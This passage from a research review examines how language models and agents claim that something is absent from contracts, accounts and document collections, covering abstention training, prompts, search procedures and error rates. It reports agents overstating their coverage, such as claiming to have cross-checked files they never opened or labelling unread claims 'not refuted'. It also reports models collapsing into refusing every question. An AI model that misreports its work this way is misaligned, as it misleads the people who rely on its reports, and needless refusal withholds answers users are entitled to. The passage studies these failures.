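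| Worked examples only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% | 0.99 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% | 0.87 |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for wrong refusals | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% | 1.28 |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% | 1.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 8.5% | 78.6% | 1.43 |

Abstain-R1 gave the right explanation for 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 0.6% for the starting model and 46.5% for DeepSeek-R1. It separates answerable from unanswerable questions almost as well as DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, so training can teach this skill. Training without the one-point penalty nearly doubled the wrong refusals but barely changed d', the measure of how well the model separates the two kinds of question. This suggests that the penalty affected how readily the model refused more than how well it recognised unanswerable questions.

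Liang and colleagues describe the drawback of learning to abstain as a modest rise in wrong refusals, from 18.8% to 20.4%. But the starting model already refused too much, so the better comparison is with a model given the same training without the unanswerable questions. That model wrongly declined only 0.5% of answerable questions and got ten percentage points more of them right.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports no harm to performance on other tasks after two models were trained to refuse unanswerable questions. It also reports that a model learned to avoid errors by putting less information in its answers. A model that did this when summarising a contract could omit a clause without visibly refusing anything.

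### When training collapses into refusal

Zhou and colleagues found that the share of unanswerable questions in the training data can by itself determine whether a model learns to decline selectively. They trained a model by giving it 1 point for a correct "No Answer", up to 2 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. When 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model correctly declined 123 of the 322 unanswerable test questions and wrongly declined 228 of the 2,544 answerable ones. When they raised the share to 50%, it declined all 2,866 test questions.

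The reward explains much of this. Suppose a model that answers every question earns an average of 0.9 on those that have an answer. If 12.4% of the questions are unanswerable, it earns an average of 0.79 overall, while a model that declines every question earns 0.12. If 50% are unanswerable, answering everything earns 0.45 and declining everything earns 0.50. A model that could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones would earn more than either, but it would first have to learn to read the passages, which is harder than learning to decline.

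The collapse is also hard to reverse. *KARL* (2026) describes how, early in training, the groups of replies from which a model learns about abstaining mostly contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining scores best in those groups. Once the model abstains every time, all the replies in a group score the same and it stops learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents this as a caveat to Kalai's proposal, since penalising errors may specify the right behaviour without giving the model a way to learn it.

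One remedy is to adjust the reward for refusing during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) starts with a higher reward for refusing questions the model usually gets wrong, then lowers the reward if the model refuses too often and raises it if the model refuses too rarely.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, changed what the training maximises. They gave 1 point for success, t for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error, so attempting an answer pays only if the chance of success exceeds t. Standard methods maximise the average reward. The researchers proved that under those methods the push to change shrinks towards zero as a model settles on a single kind of outcome. They maximise this instead:

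(1 − t) × log P(success) + t × log P(no error)

The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so a model that always abstains keeps getting a strong training signal to attempt an answer. With t at 0.4, a small model trained with a standard method abstained on every training problem. When trained with the new method, the model solved 21% and abstained on 58%.

They also trained a larger model, with four billion parameters, to follow five levels of caution stated in the prompt. On AIME, a mathematics competition, moving from the least cautious level to the most cautious cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. At the most cautious level, at most two-thirds of the model's answers were right. The reward for that level made answering worthwhile only when an answer was more than 80% likely to be right,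 so the model still answered too often.

### Whether the skill carries over

A contract-review product would need abstention to work on documents unlike those used in training, and the evidence on whether it does conflicts. Arora and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics, but it also abstained sensibly on AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable questions from fields such as medicine and history. Its F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.47 at a low level of caution to 0.68 at the highest, compared with 0.59 for a standard model of the same size.

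Zhou and colleagues saw the opposite when they moved a model from questions about time to SQuAD 2.0. Before training, it declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions but also 1,047 of 1,469 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning, it declined only 11 of the unanswerable questions and 4 of the answerable ones. Asked which country no longer uses the Bowl of Hygieia as a symbol of pharmacy, it answered "Netherlands", because the passage mentions the symbol's use there. This model was smaller than Arora's, and its reward never favored abstaining over a wrong guess on answerable questions. Either difference could explain the result.

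Trained abstention can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, which it hadn't seen in training, the model answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that share to at least 93%. A law firm could undo the effect of such training by asking for short answers.

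### Long documents with matched questions

Little published training on long documents pairs questions about present items with questions about absent ones. Recent projects on long texts mostly use questions whose answers are in the text. The 46,000 training questions in *LongRLVR* (2026) all have answers grounded in particular passages. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens and keeps only questions with two to five passages of evidence. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) includes needles that share no keywords with the question, as NoLiMa does, but the needles are still in the text. On such data, a model is never wrong to assume that the text contains the answer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that when all the synthetic long-text questions were about supplied documents, the model came to rely too heavily on those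 documents.

Training on questions with missing answers usually uses shorter texts. *GRACE* (2026), for example, rewards models for citing evidence in retrieved passages or abstaining when the passages are insufficient. The test closest to an existence question is in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026), which inserted a medical fact into French clinical texts and trained models to judge whether a given fact was present. It used 1,500 balanced pairs, and each absent fact had the same form as a present one, such as 500 mg of tramadol by mouth instead of 200 mg of morphine by injection. But the models only classify text, and the longest texts had 8,192 tokens, about a third of a forty-page agreement.

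Training a model to make reliable absence claims about contracts would need data with several features:

- Each agreement should come in two versions that differ only in whether they contain the item. Writing them from a database, as Roig did, is easier than deleting clauses, because traces of a deleted item often remain elsewhere, as Fox and colleagues found.
- Both versions should contain near-matches. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four models correctly declined 95% of the time when the passages were random, but only 74–77% when three search tools had picked passages on the right topic.
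- Present and absent items should be equally common for every kind of clause and at every length. Otherwise the model can learn that long files or rare clauses mean "no".
- In a third version, the annex that might hold the clause should be missing, so that the right reply is "cannot tell".

According to *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), earlier methods don't explicitly teach a model to change its confidence as the evidence changes. The third version would also teach this, by showing the model the same question with and without the annex. Only the complete file would justify a confident "absent".

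Existence questions suit this kind of training because each has a yes-or-no outcome. The model could state a probability that the clause is present, and the trainer could subtract from its reward the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if present, 0 if absent). This penalty, called the Brier score, is lowest on average when the model states the probability it believes. If the clause turns out to be present in 70% of cases that look alike to the model, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. A probability is also more useful to a lawyer than a bare refusal, because the lawyer can use it to decide how much risk to accept.

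Probabilities learned from balanced data would need to be corrected for how common the clause is in practice. In a set where half the contracts have the clause, a "no" from the model in the first example is right 76% of the time, and a calibrated model would learn to report that figure. If 90% of contracts contain the clause, the correction would multiply the odds of absence by one-ninth, which brings the probability from 76% back down to 26%.

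## Prompts and search procedures that make a claim of absence checkable

A lawyer can't retrain a model but can choose its instructions and how it searches the agreement. Instructions can make the model more cautious, and a search procedure can also leave a record for someone else to check.

### "Don't make it up"

A prompt can try to prevent invented answers by forbidding them. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested this instruction on long texts in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They condensed Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* to ten lengths, up to each model's maximum input, and inserted made-up facts about its characters. Each model then answered 30 questions in one reply. Ten asked for stated facts, ten needed an inference from those facts, and ten had no answer in the text.

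The standard prompt told the model to infer the most logical answer from the text if the text didn't state one. The stricter prompt allowed the reply "Not mentioned in the text or story", prohibited any inference beyond the text, and ended with "Don't make it up." The table shows how scores at each model's maximum length changed under the stricter prompt.

| Model and length | Stated facts right | Inferences right | Invented answers |
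| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1M | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 14% → 14% |
| ChatGPT-5 mini, 272K | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 27% → 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 175K | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 22% → 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, 128K | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 16% → 13% |

Only ChatGPT-5 mini changed much. It invented far less, but it also withheld correct answers, including many that needed inference. Averaged over all lengths, it lost six points on stated facts and four on inferences.

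Signal detection theory separates a model's ability to tell present facts from absent ones (d') from its bias towards one response (c). Here, a hit is a right answer on a stated fact, and a false confirmation is an invented answer. At maximum length, ChatGPT-5 mini's d' was 1.84 with the standard prompt and 1.86 with the stricter one, while c moved from −0.31 to +0.35. The stricter prompt shifted the model's bias from answering to saying "not mentioned", without making it better at telling present from absent.

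The stricter prompt changes two things at once, so the results don't show whether the permission or the prohibition had the effect. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suspect that softer wording would lose fewer correct answers, but they didn't test this.

Their figures also bear on the conflict between Roig's and Eliav's results. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated nothing in Eliav's test, at up to 128K tokens. In their own test, it invented answers to 17–18% of the unanswerable questions, averaged over all lengths, whether or not the prompt offered "not mentioned" as a reply. Since the same model can produce both results, neither the age of the models nor the lack of a "not mentioned" option can fully explain the conflict. The remaining explanations are differences in the text, the questions and the marking.

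In a further test at maximum length, the researchers scattered ten facts through the text in nine layouts, such as evenly, bunched in the middle, or mostly near the two ends. With the facts in a bell curve around the middle, ChatGPT-5 mini answered 60% of the stated-fact questions under the standard prompt and none under the stricter one. With a sharper peak in the middle, it answered none under either prompt, so the stricter instruction can't explain that failure. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili report a highly significant gap between the sharply peaked layout and one on which the model got all ten right. But their test treats the ten answers as independent, although the model gave them in a single reply and may have repeated one failure by writing "not mentioned" for every question.

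On those failed quizzes the model scored 100% on the questions without an answer, as any model that declines everything would.

### What a quotation proves

A lawyer can tell the model to quote the passage behind every "yes", and a program can then search the agreement for the quoted words. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that does this when it compares a new research paper with earlier ones. The match is approximate, so small copying errors don't matter. If the system can't find a quotation, it downgrades the judgment based on it to "cannot refute".

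In contract review, that rule would turn a "yes" into a "no" whenever the model garbled a real clause. Failed matches often have a real source. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), 7.7% of the passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave as evidence failed to match the source at a similarity threshold of 80%. Without passages about tables and figures, which software often scrambles when it extracts text from a PDF, only 1.4% failed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI agents, used a rule-based checker to trace claims to their sources. Among the claims the checker couldn't certify, 80% of those that a language model judged traceable were in fact traceable. When a quotation fails to match, the answer should stay open until someone has checked the document again.

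A quotation that matches the document's text can still be the wrong kind of passage, such as a non-solicitation clause quoted as a non-compete, so someone still has to read it. Choosing the right passage is harder than choosing the right document. In one comparison in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), a Qwen model had an F1 score of 49 for the documents it cited and 24 for the passages.

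A model that answers "no" has no passage to quote as evidence, so the nearest substitute is to have it quote the passages that came closest to a mention and explain why it rejected them.

### Four ways to search

The simplest procedure is one reading. The user supplies the whole agreement and asks the question.

Retrieval gives the model only a few passages of the agreement, perhaps eight. A program cuts the agreement into passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question, then selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

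Keyword search looks for chosen words in every line, and anyone who repeats it gets the same result.

To check every passage, a program splits the agreement into pieces and asks the model the same question about each one. This resembles fact-by-fact checking of clinical notes, except that it compares one item with many passages.

| Procedure | What a "no" means | How it can be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
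| One reading | The model received all the text and reported nothing | The model overlooked the clause, and nothing shows where |
| Retrieval | The selected passages don't contain the clause | The clause is in a passage that the search left out |
| Keyword search | The text doesn't contain those words | The clause uses other words, or the file garbles them |
| Check of every passage | The model rejected each passage | The model misjudged one, or the term is spread over several |

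A "no" is most informative when the model has checked every passage, but checking every passage also creates the most chances for a false "yes", as the near-match formula predicts.

A search that finds nothing shows absence only if it covered every relevant record, as *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) states. A lookup can also fail, as *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) points out. A keyword search of a scanned page with no readable text returns no hits, just like a search of a page that lacks the word, so the software should record "search failed" and "nothing found" as different results.

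A prompt can make the model assess coverage first. In one version of their test, Min and colleagues asked the model only to state what the question covered, what the evidence covered, and whether the evidence was complete for that question. A fixed rule then turned the model's judgment of completeness into "no" or "unknown".

### Five questions without an answer

*Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) compared several procedures on one document, the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat. Gemini 2.5 Pro used each procedure to answer 51 questions, five of which had no answer in the accounts. In some procedures the model worked as an agent, choosing its own searches and able to keep searching. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

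| Search | All questions right | Unanswerable ones answered | Times it declined | Declined rightly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top passages by meaning (dense retrieval) | 15.7% | 4 of 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Top passages by meaning and keyword | 29.4% | 3 of 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Top passages by keyword | 51.0% | 2 of 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Agent searching by meaning | 27.5% | 0 of 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Agent with the researchers' keyword tool | 58.8% | 2 of 5 | 4 | 3 |
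| Agent with plain keyword search | 66.7% | 0 of 5 | 5 | 5 |

Dense retrieval answered four of the five unanswerable questions, while the agent with plain keyword search answered none. Five questions are too few to rank the systems, as Tamang and colleagues say. The two procedures differed on four questions, and even if they were equally prone to inventing answers, all four differences would favour the same procedure by chance one time in eight.

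The wrong refusals are more informative, because 46 questions did have an answer. With dense retrieval, the model declined to answer 12 times, and 11 of those refusals were wrong. In a trial run, the researchers asked for the difference between two figures 47 lines apart in the accounts. The model correctly replied that one of them, the fiscal deficit, was not in its excerpts, although it was in the accounts.

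Dense retrieval did better when it passed on 16 passages instead of eight, getting 35.3% of all questions right. The accounts are also unusually hard for it, since 87% of the lines are rows of tables full of similar numbers. In a contract, where a clause may share no words with the question, searching by meaning could find clauses that a keyword search would miss.

Keyword search can also miss text that is in the document. The accounts contain 14,269 numbers printed with commas, so a literal search for 48964.89 doesn't find 48,964.89. Conversion from PDF split 1,719 words across table cells. The researchers' tool ignores such differences, and a lawyer searching a converted contract for a sum of money needs a tool that does the same.

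### Searching thousands of documents

Reading every document gets expensive when the question concerns a company's whole archive. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tests whether agents can find every relevant document in a large collection. Its ten tasks include finding contract clauses of a given kind, medical papers that report a given drug reaction, and statements that contradict the passage beside them. The collections hold between 4,676 and 290,956 documents, about 5% of which are relevant.

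GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Both programs let a model search files and run code. Each agent did every task ten times, on random halves of the collection. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program that passed every document to the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna in batches of up to 20.

| System | Relevant documents found | Results that were right | Tokens used per token of text | Cost of ten tasks |
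| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.06 | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | 0.08 | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | 2.56 | $317 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | 1.61 | $29 |

The third column is probably too low. A model that reviewed 1,000 apparent false positives blamed the answer key for 58.5% of them.

The agents could recognise a relevant document when they read it. On samples of 100 documents, half of them relevant, all three had F1 scores of about 93% or 94%. In the large collections, the Codex agents left most documents unread. They looked at a sample, wrote rules for spotting relevant documents, and ran the rules over the rest. In a run on the full set of 290,956 statements, Sol wrote rules based on negations, numbers and dates, and found 18% of the contradictions. About 99% of the documents never reached the model. In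 another task, Astra looked for words in a claim that were missing from the claim's evidence. This check missed a false claim that had swapped two reviewers' ratings, because both numbers appeared in the evidence.

This strategy gets worse as the collection grows. Sol found 80% of the relevant documents when given a tenth of each collection, but 48% when given the whole. Opus fell only from 84% to 81%.

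Opus usually divided the documents among sub-agents, copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. On the same 290,956 statements, it gave them 179 batches and found 80% of the contradictions. But reading everything also produced more false confirmations. The sub-agents marked 5,161 statements as contradictions they were unsure about. Opus checked 30 of these, judged about 23 to be real, and kept all 5,161, but only 26% were real according to the answer key. In a search for errors in medical notes, Opus told the sub-agents to expect an error in about half the notes, when the true share was 3.8%. About half of its results were wrong.

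For contract clauses, the choice of strategy hardly affected how many relevant clauses were found. The collection has 8,306 clauses from the contracts that Hendrycks and colleagues labelled, and at about 700,000 tokens it is small enough for a model to read most of it. All four systems found 91% or 92% of the relevant clauses, so each missed about one in eleven. Luna cost 34 cents, and the agents cost between $2 and $9.

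### What agents say about their coverage

A list of results makes a claim of absence, because it implies that nothing else in the collection qualifies. Zhang and colleagues read the final message of all 300 runs to see whether it included a statement that the list might be incomplete. That statement was missing from 184 of the 200 Codex runs. It appeared in 72 of the 100 Opus 5.5 runs, and another 27 included only a limit of the method, such as keyword filtering.

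The prompts asked for a list of results in a file and didn't ask how many records the agent had reviewed, so the runs that didn't mention the gap show what a user gets by default. Asking for this explicitly might fix much of the problem. In one of the 16 Codex runs that did mention the gap, the agent wrote that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed".

In one run, the agent Astra had to find claims that their evidence refuted. Its program labelled every unreviewed claim "not refuted" and assigned a confidence of 72% to 90%, depending on how many words the claim shared with its evidence. This was more misleading than leaving those claims unlabelled. Of the 404 refuted claims that Astra missed, 269 had never reached the model.

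A message can also mislead without a false statement. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported having "cross-checked" 240 files when it had never opened 219 of them. In another case, Claude Opus 5 reported during a software review that it had read about 100 files in full. It also named the groups of files it had only searched by keyword and listed the keywords. A user can tell from that message where to look next, but can't be sure that the model caught everything in the files it read. Opus 5 missed two planted faults in files that it had read from start to finish.

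### A record of a negative search

*Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reads the logs of AI agents working together and judges whether they did what the task required. For example, if an agent must cancel an order once a manager withdraws approval, the system can find a violation only by establishing that no valid cancellation took place before the deadline.

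The system splits the log into pages, and a model looks for a cancellation on each. A program then writes a record with these entries:

- the event that marks the deadline
- every event that the search covered
- the number of pages, and the number that the model finished
- a negative result for each page, with a short reason

If the model finds a valid cancellation on any page, the system can't issue the record. If a page is missing, the finding becomes "unknown" instead of "absent". In the paper's worked example, the verdict changes from "violation" to "undetermined" when the number of finished pages goes from one to zero. The program fills in the counts itself instead of relying on the model's account of what it read.

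The record proves that the search was complete, but the model may have misread a page, and the log may be missing the channel on which someone cancelled the order. When Yu and colleagues deleted evidence from logs, the wider system still reported "no violation" in 25 of 76 cases where the remaining evidence no longer supported any verdict.

### An absence report for a contract

The same kind of record would suit the forty-page distribution agreement. Suppose a lawyer asks whether anything in it stops the distributor from selling competing goods, and the model finds nothing. Instead of a bare "no", the lawyer could receive this:

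| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Finding | None found in the text covered. Cannot tell for the whole agreement. |
| Text covered | Pages 1–16 and 18–40, in 118 passages, each checked separately |
| Wordings tried | "non-compete", "competing", "similar goods", "rival", "exclusive": no matches except in clause 12 |
| Nearest passages | Clause 12, page 19: the distributor shall not recruit staff from the supplier or any "competing" business. Rejected because it concerns hiring. Clause 9, page 14: the distributor shall devote all its premises and staff to the supplier's goods. Rejected because it doesn't mention other goods. |
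| Parts unread | Page 17, a scan without readable text. Annex C, which clause 3 mentions but the file lacks. |

Software should use its own log to list which parts of the document were read, which were not, and which passages matched the keywords, because agents' descriptions of their coverage are unreliable. The model supplies the passages that come closest to a mention and its reasons for rejecting them.

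In this example, clause 9 implies the restriction, but the model read it and misjudged it. A bare "no" would have hidden the mistake, but a lawyer who reads the two nearest passages will probably notice it. The list of wordings also helps, because a lawyer who sees that "other manufacturers" is missing from it can search for that phrase in seconds.

Unread text matters most for common clauses. If a clause is equally likely to be anywhere in the agreement, the effective hit rate is the model's hit rate multiplied by the share of the text it read. For a clause that 90% of contracts contain, a model with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-confirmation rate is right in 68% of its "no" answers if it reads everything, but in only 42% if it reads nine-tenths of the text. An annex that the agreement cites for its "non-competition obligations" is more likely to contain a non-compete clause than an average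 page, so leaving it out lowers the effective hit rate by more than its length suggests.

The lawyer can also estimate how often the model wrongly rejects passages by reading a random sample of the rejected ones, as lawyers do with discarded documents in disclosure.

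## Consequences for contract review, legal disclosure and audit

Lawyers and auditors are often paid to establish that something is absent. A company buying another wants to know that no contract restricts the business, and an auditor has to judge whether the accounts leave out a debt. False confirmations and missed mentions both cost money in this work, but usually at different times and to different people.

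### What each error costs

A lawyer can reject a wrongly quoted passage in about a minute. The lawyer would have to reread the whole agreement to find a clause the model missed. That might take two hours, and the lawyer has no particular reason to do it for this agreement.

A missed clause can cause problems long after the review. *‘Missed-MFN-Gate’ and AI Contract Review* (Waisberg, 2025) discusses a comparison of four legal AI products, three of which missed a term in a services agreement that promised a client access to staff "no less favorable than what it provides any other customer". The fourth product and a human lawyer found it. Waisberg regards the term as a standard most-favoured-nation clause, a type that can bind whoever buys the supplier to old promises made to its customers. Waisberg's company sells a competing product, which he reports found the clause every time.

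Waisberg then tried GPT-4o, which answered that the agreement had no most-favoured-nation clause. Later the same day it again found no explicit clause, but quoted the passage as the closest match. The second answer is far more useful, because a lawyer can read the passage and disagree. The conclusion is also defensible, since the term covers access to staff, whereas the usual definition concerns better terms on the goods, services or technology being sold. A client hoping for price protection would accept the model's answer, though a buyer worried about inherited obligations would agree with Waisberg.

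A false confirmation does little harm only if somebody reads the quotation. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) gives the example of a company that relies for months on an invented liability cap that reviewers missed. A firm that loads a model's answers straight into its contract database runs this risk with every "yes".

### Error rates on real contracts

Researchers can measure both errors with CUAD, the collection of labelled contracts that Tekin also used. Hendrycks and colleagues labelled 13,101 clauses of 41 kinds in 510 contracts, which range from a few pages to well over a hundred. The test set has 102 contracts, each with one question for every kind of clause, which makes 4,182 questions in total. About 70% of them (2,938) have no answer in the contract.

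*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) put these questions to 19 models. Each model received the whole contract and had to return the relevant sentences or reply "no related clause". Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that reply wrongly 1.1% of the time and GPT-4.1 7.1%. These must be percentages of the questions that have an answer, because another model's rate was 30.6%, and fewer than 30.6% of all the questions have an answer.

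Liu and colleagues didn't publish false-confirmation rates, but their other scores allow an estimate. They report F1, which weights precision (P) and recall (R) equally, and F2, which gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

Solving this together with the earlier formula for F1 gives

R = 3 / (5/F2 − 2/F1)  and  1/P = 2/F1 − 1/R

Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 of 0.497 and F2 of 0.604 imply a recall of 0.71 and a precision of 0.38. At those rates, it found the clause for about 877 of the 1,244 answerable questions and returned text for about 1,409 of the 2,938 questions without an answer, a false-confirmation rate of 48%. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 gives a recall of 0.69, a precision of 0.60 and a false-confirmation rate of 20%.

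These two rates are estimates, not published results. They hold only if Liu and colleagues pooled all the questions before calculating F1 and F2, rather than averaging scores over the 41 kinds of clause. Their definitions count individual questions, which suggests pooling, but they don't state it outright. The calculation gives a possible rate for all 19 models, which is consistent with pooling but doesn't prove it.

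Recall here is also stricter than a hit rate, because Liu and colleagues counted a clause as found only if the model returned the whole labelled passage. GPT-4.1 returned something for 93% of the answerable questions but the full passage for only 69%.

Missing labels could inflate the estimates, since a model that finds a clause the annotators overlooked is counted as making a false confirmation. If 5% of the supposedly unanswerable questions had an answer and the models found every one, the rates would fall to about 45% for Gemini and 16% for GPT-4.1. Missing labels could explain all of Gemini's 48% only if the annotators had overlooked clauses on 1,409 questions while finding them on 1,244. That is hard to believe of law students who, according to COHUBICOL's *Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD)*, trained for 70 to 100 hours before labelling the contracts.

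The small model Gemma 3 4B never wrongly replied "no related clause", which Liu and colleagues call impressive. But the same calculation suggests that it returned text for about 84% of the questions that had no answer, so it may have avoided the error simply because it rarely gave that reply.

### Similar ability, different leans

Yadav and Gurugubelli tested newer models on all 510 contracts, three times each, and published both error rates. The table compares their results with four from Liu and colleagues, for which the false-confirmation rates are estimated as above. A model counts as missing a clause only if it reported nothing. d' measures how well a model tells present clauses from absent ones, and a negative c means the model leans towards answering "yes".

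| Model | Present clauses missed | Absent clauses confirmed | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Liu) | 1.1% | 48% | 2.34 | −1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Liu) | 2.5% | 32% | 2.43 | −0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 (Liu) | 7.1% | 20% | 2.31 | −0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B (Liu) | 24.8% | 6% | 2.22 | +0.43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Yadav) | 4.5% | 19.1% | 2.57 | −0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 (Yadav) | 11.6% | 11.8% | 2.38 | 0.00 |
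| Qwen3 32B (Yadav) | 10.8% | 13.4% | 2.35 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Yadav) | 18.0% | 7.7% | 2.34 | +0.26 |

The d' values all lie between 2.2 and 2.6, although the models range from a small open one to expensive commercial ones. The models differ in how readily they say "yes". Gemini 2.5 Pro confirms too much and Qwen3 8B misses too much, so generalizing from either one alone would be misleading.

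These figures are not good evidence that all eight models read contracts equally well, because disputable labels limit every model's d' and the figures pool easy clauses with hard ones. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, had an F1 of about 0.9 or more on governing law and close to zero on uncapped liability. The strongest models of late 2026 may also do better than these eight. All three frontier agents that Zhang and colleagues tested had very high recall when they searched CUAD's clauses.

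Accuracy is a bad way to choose among the four models Yadav and Gurugubelli tested. Llama 3.3 70B was the most accurate, at 89.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash the least, at 85.6%. But Llama missed four times as many clauses as Gemini. It scored higher because it answered "yes" less often, and about two-thirds of the questions concern clauses that are absent.

A model can find a clause and still get its content wrong. Yadav and Gurugubelli had another model compare each detected clause with the labelled text under strict rules, which counted a dropped exception as an error. By that standard, 51–57% of the correctly detected clauses contained errors. The rate was 65–74% for obligations and amounts, and 29–35% for dates and periods. A lawyer who checks that a non-compete exists should therefore also read it in the contract, since the model may have left out the part that limits it.

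Two other tests of recent models provide less evidence about how well models recognise that something is absent. Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Good Clauses*, compared five commercial models with one made by their employer, Onit, on 24 contracts. GPT-5.4 found more items than Claude Opus 4.6 (recall of 90% against 86%), but a smaller share of what it returned matched the lawyers' labels (precision of 69% against 78%). This looks like a tendency to answer "yes". But the researchers chose contracts in which a first pass had found at least 22 of the 26 items, so there were few absent items to confirm. A date in the wrong format could also count as an error.

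*ContractScrub* tests how well models do the final check of a contract for drafting mistakes, such as wrong cross-references and misused defined terms, using contracts that experienced lawyers prepared for the purpose. Only one frontier model had an average recall above 60%, so a report of "no further errors" from one of these models is weak evidence that none remain.

### When cheap errors add up

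CUAD's contracts contain on average about 13 of the 41 kinds of clause. At the rates in the table, Gemini 3 Flash would make about 5.3 false confirmations and miss 0.6 clauses per contract, while Llama 3.3 70B would make 2.1 false confirmations and miss 2.4 clauses. Gemini's errors do less harm in total if a missed clause is more than 1.8 times as harmful as a false confirmation. That is almost certainly the case if a lawyer is going to read every quotation, because checking five extra passages takes five minutes.

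This reasoning fails for the older program that Tekin tested, which had a false-confirmation rate of 45.4%. It returned 30,464 pieces of text from 102 contracts, or about 300 per contract. At a minute each, checking the pieces from one contract would take five hours, which is longer than reading most contracts. Many of the pieces overlap, so a lawyer could dismiss several at once, but almost two-thirds came from questions about clauses that weren't in the contract. The program also missed 18% of the labelled passages.

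False confirmations were much more common for some kinds of clause than for others. Tekin aimed to recover 90% of the labelled passages for every kind. For 12 kinds, no cutoff reached that target on the contracts Tekin used to set the cutoffs, so Tekin kept the lowest one available. One of the 12 was the minimum purchase commitment, which the program reported in all 70 contracts that lacked one. For insurance clauses, the program recovered 77% of the passages and falsely reported a clause in only 3% of the contracts without one. Filters set to the same recall target can therefore range from excellent to useless, depending on the clause.

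### Disclosure and the discarded pile

In litigation, each side may have to search its own records and hand over the relevant ones, a process called disclosure in England and discovery in the United States. Under US federal rules, the lawyer who signs the response certifies that the response was made after a reasonable inquiry. The collection may hold a million documents. Software, increasingly a language model, discards most of them, and each discard amounts to a claim that the document contains nothing relevant.

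Lawyers check these claims with an elusion test. They read a random sample of the documents the search discarded and count the relevant ones. Elusion is the share of all discarded documents that are relevant.

Suppose the lawyers read 300 discarded documents and find none that is relevant. The elusion rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant documents would be (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

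p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size. One relevant document in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The minimum recall implied by a 1% bound depends on how many relevant documents the search found. If the discarded pile holds 950,000 documents, up to 9,400 of them could be relevant. A search that found 40,000 relevant documents would then have a recall of at least 81%, but one that found 5,000 could have a recall as low as 35%. To show a recall of at least 80% in the second case, the lawyers would have to read about 2,300 discarded documents and find none that are relevant.

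The bound also assumes that the people reading the sample recognise every relevant document. If they recognise only 80%, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.2%. Having the same model read the sample would not provide an independent check, because it would probably repeat its mistakes.

Drawing separate samples from the documents the model read and those it never saw can help show why it missed relevant ones. On three of the collections Zhang and colleagues searched, two of them legal, 84–98% of the relevant documents the Codex agents missed had never reached the model. When most of a relevant document's text reached an agent, the agent returned the document 91% of the time. If the relevant documents turn up mainly in the unread sample, the remedy is to have the model read more of the collection. If they turn up among the documents the model rejected, the lawyers need a better question or a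 better model.

The same test works for contracts, where the numbers are smaller. Given the two error rates, about 2.5% of Gemini 3 Flash's "no" answers on CUAD are wrong, compared with about 8.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's. A random sample of 300 "no" answers from each model would therefore contain about 8 wrong answers for Gemini and 25 for Llama. A firm should also look at the results for common and rare clauses separately.

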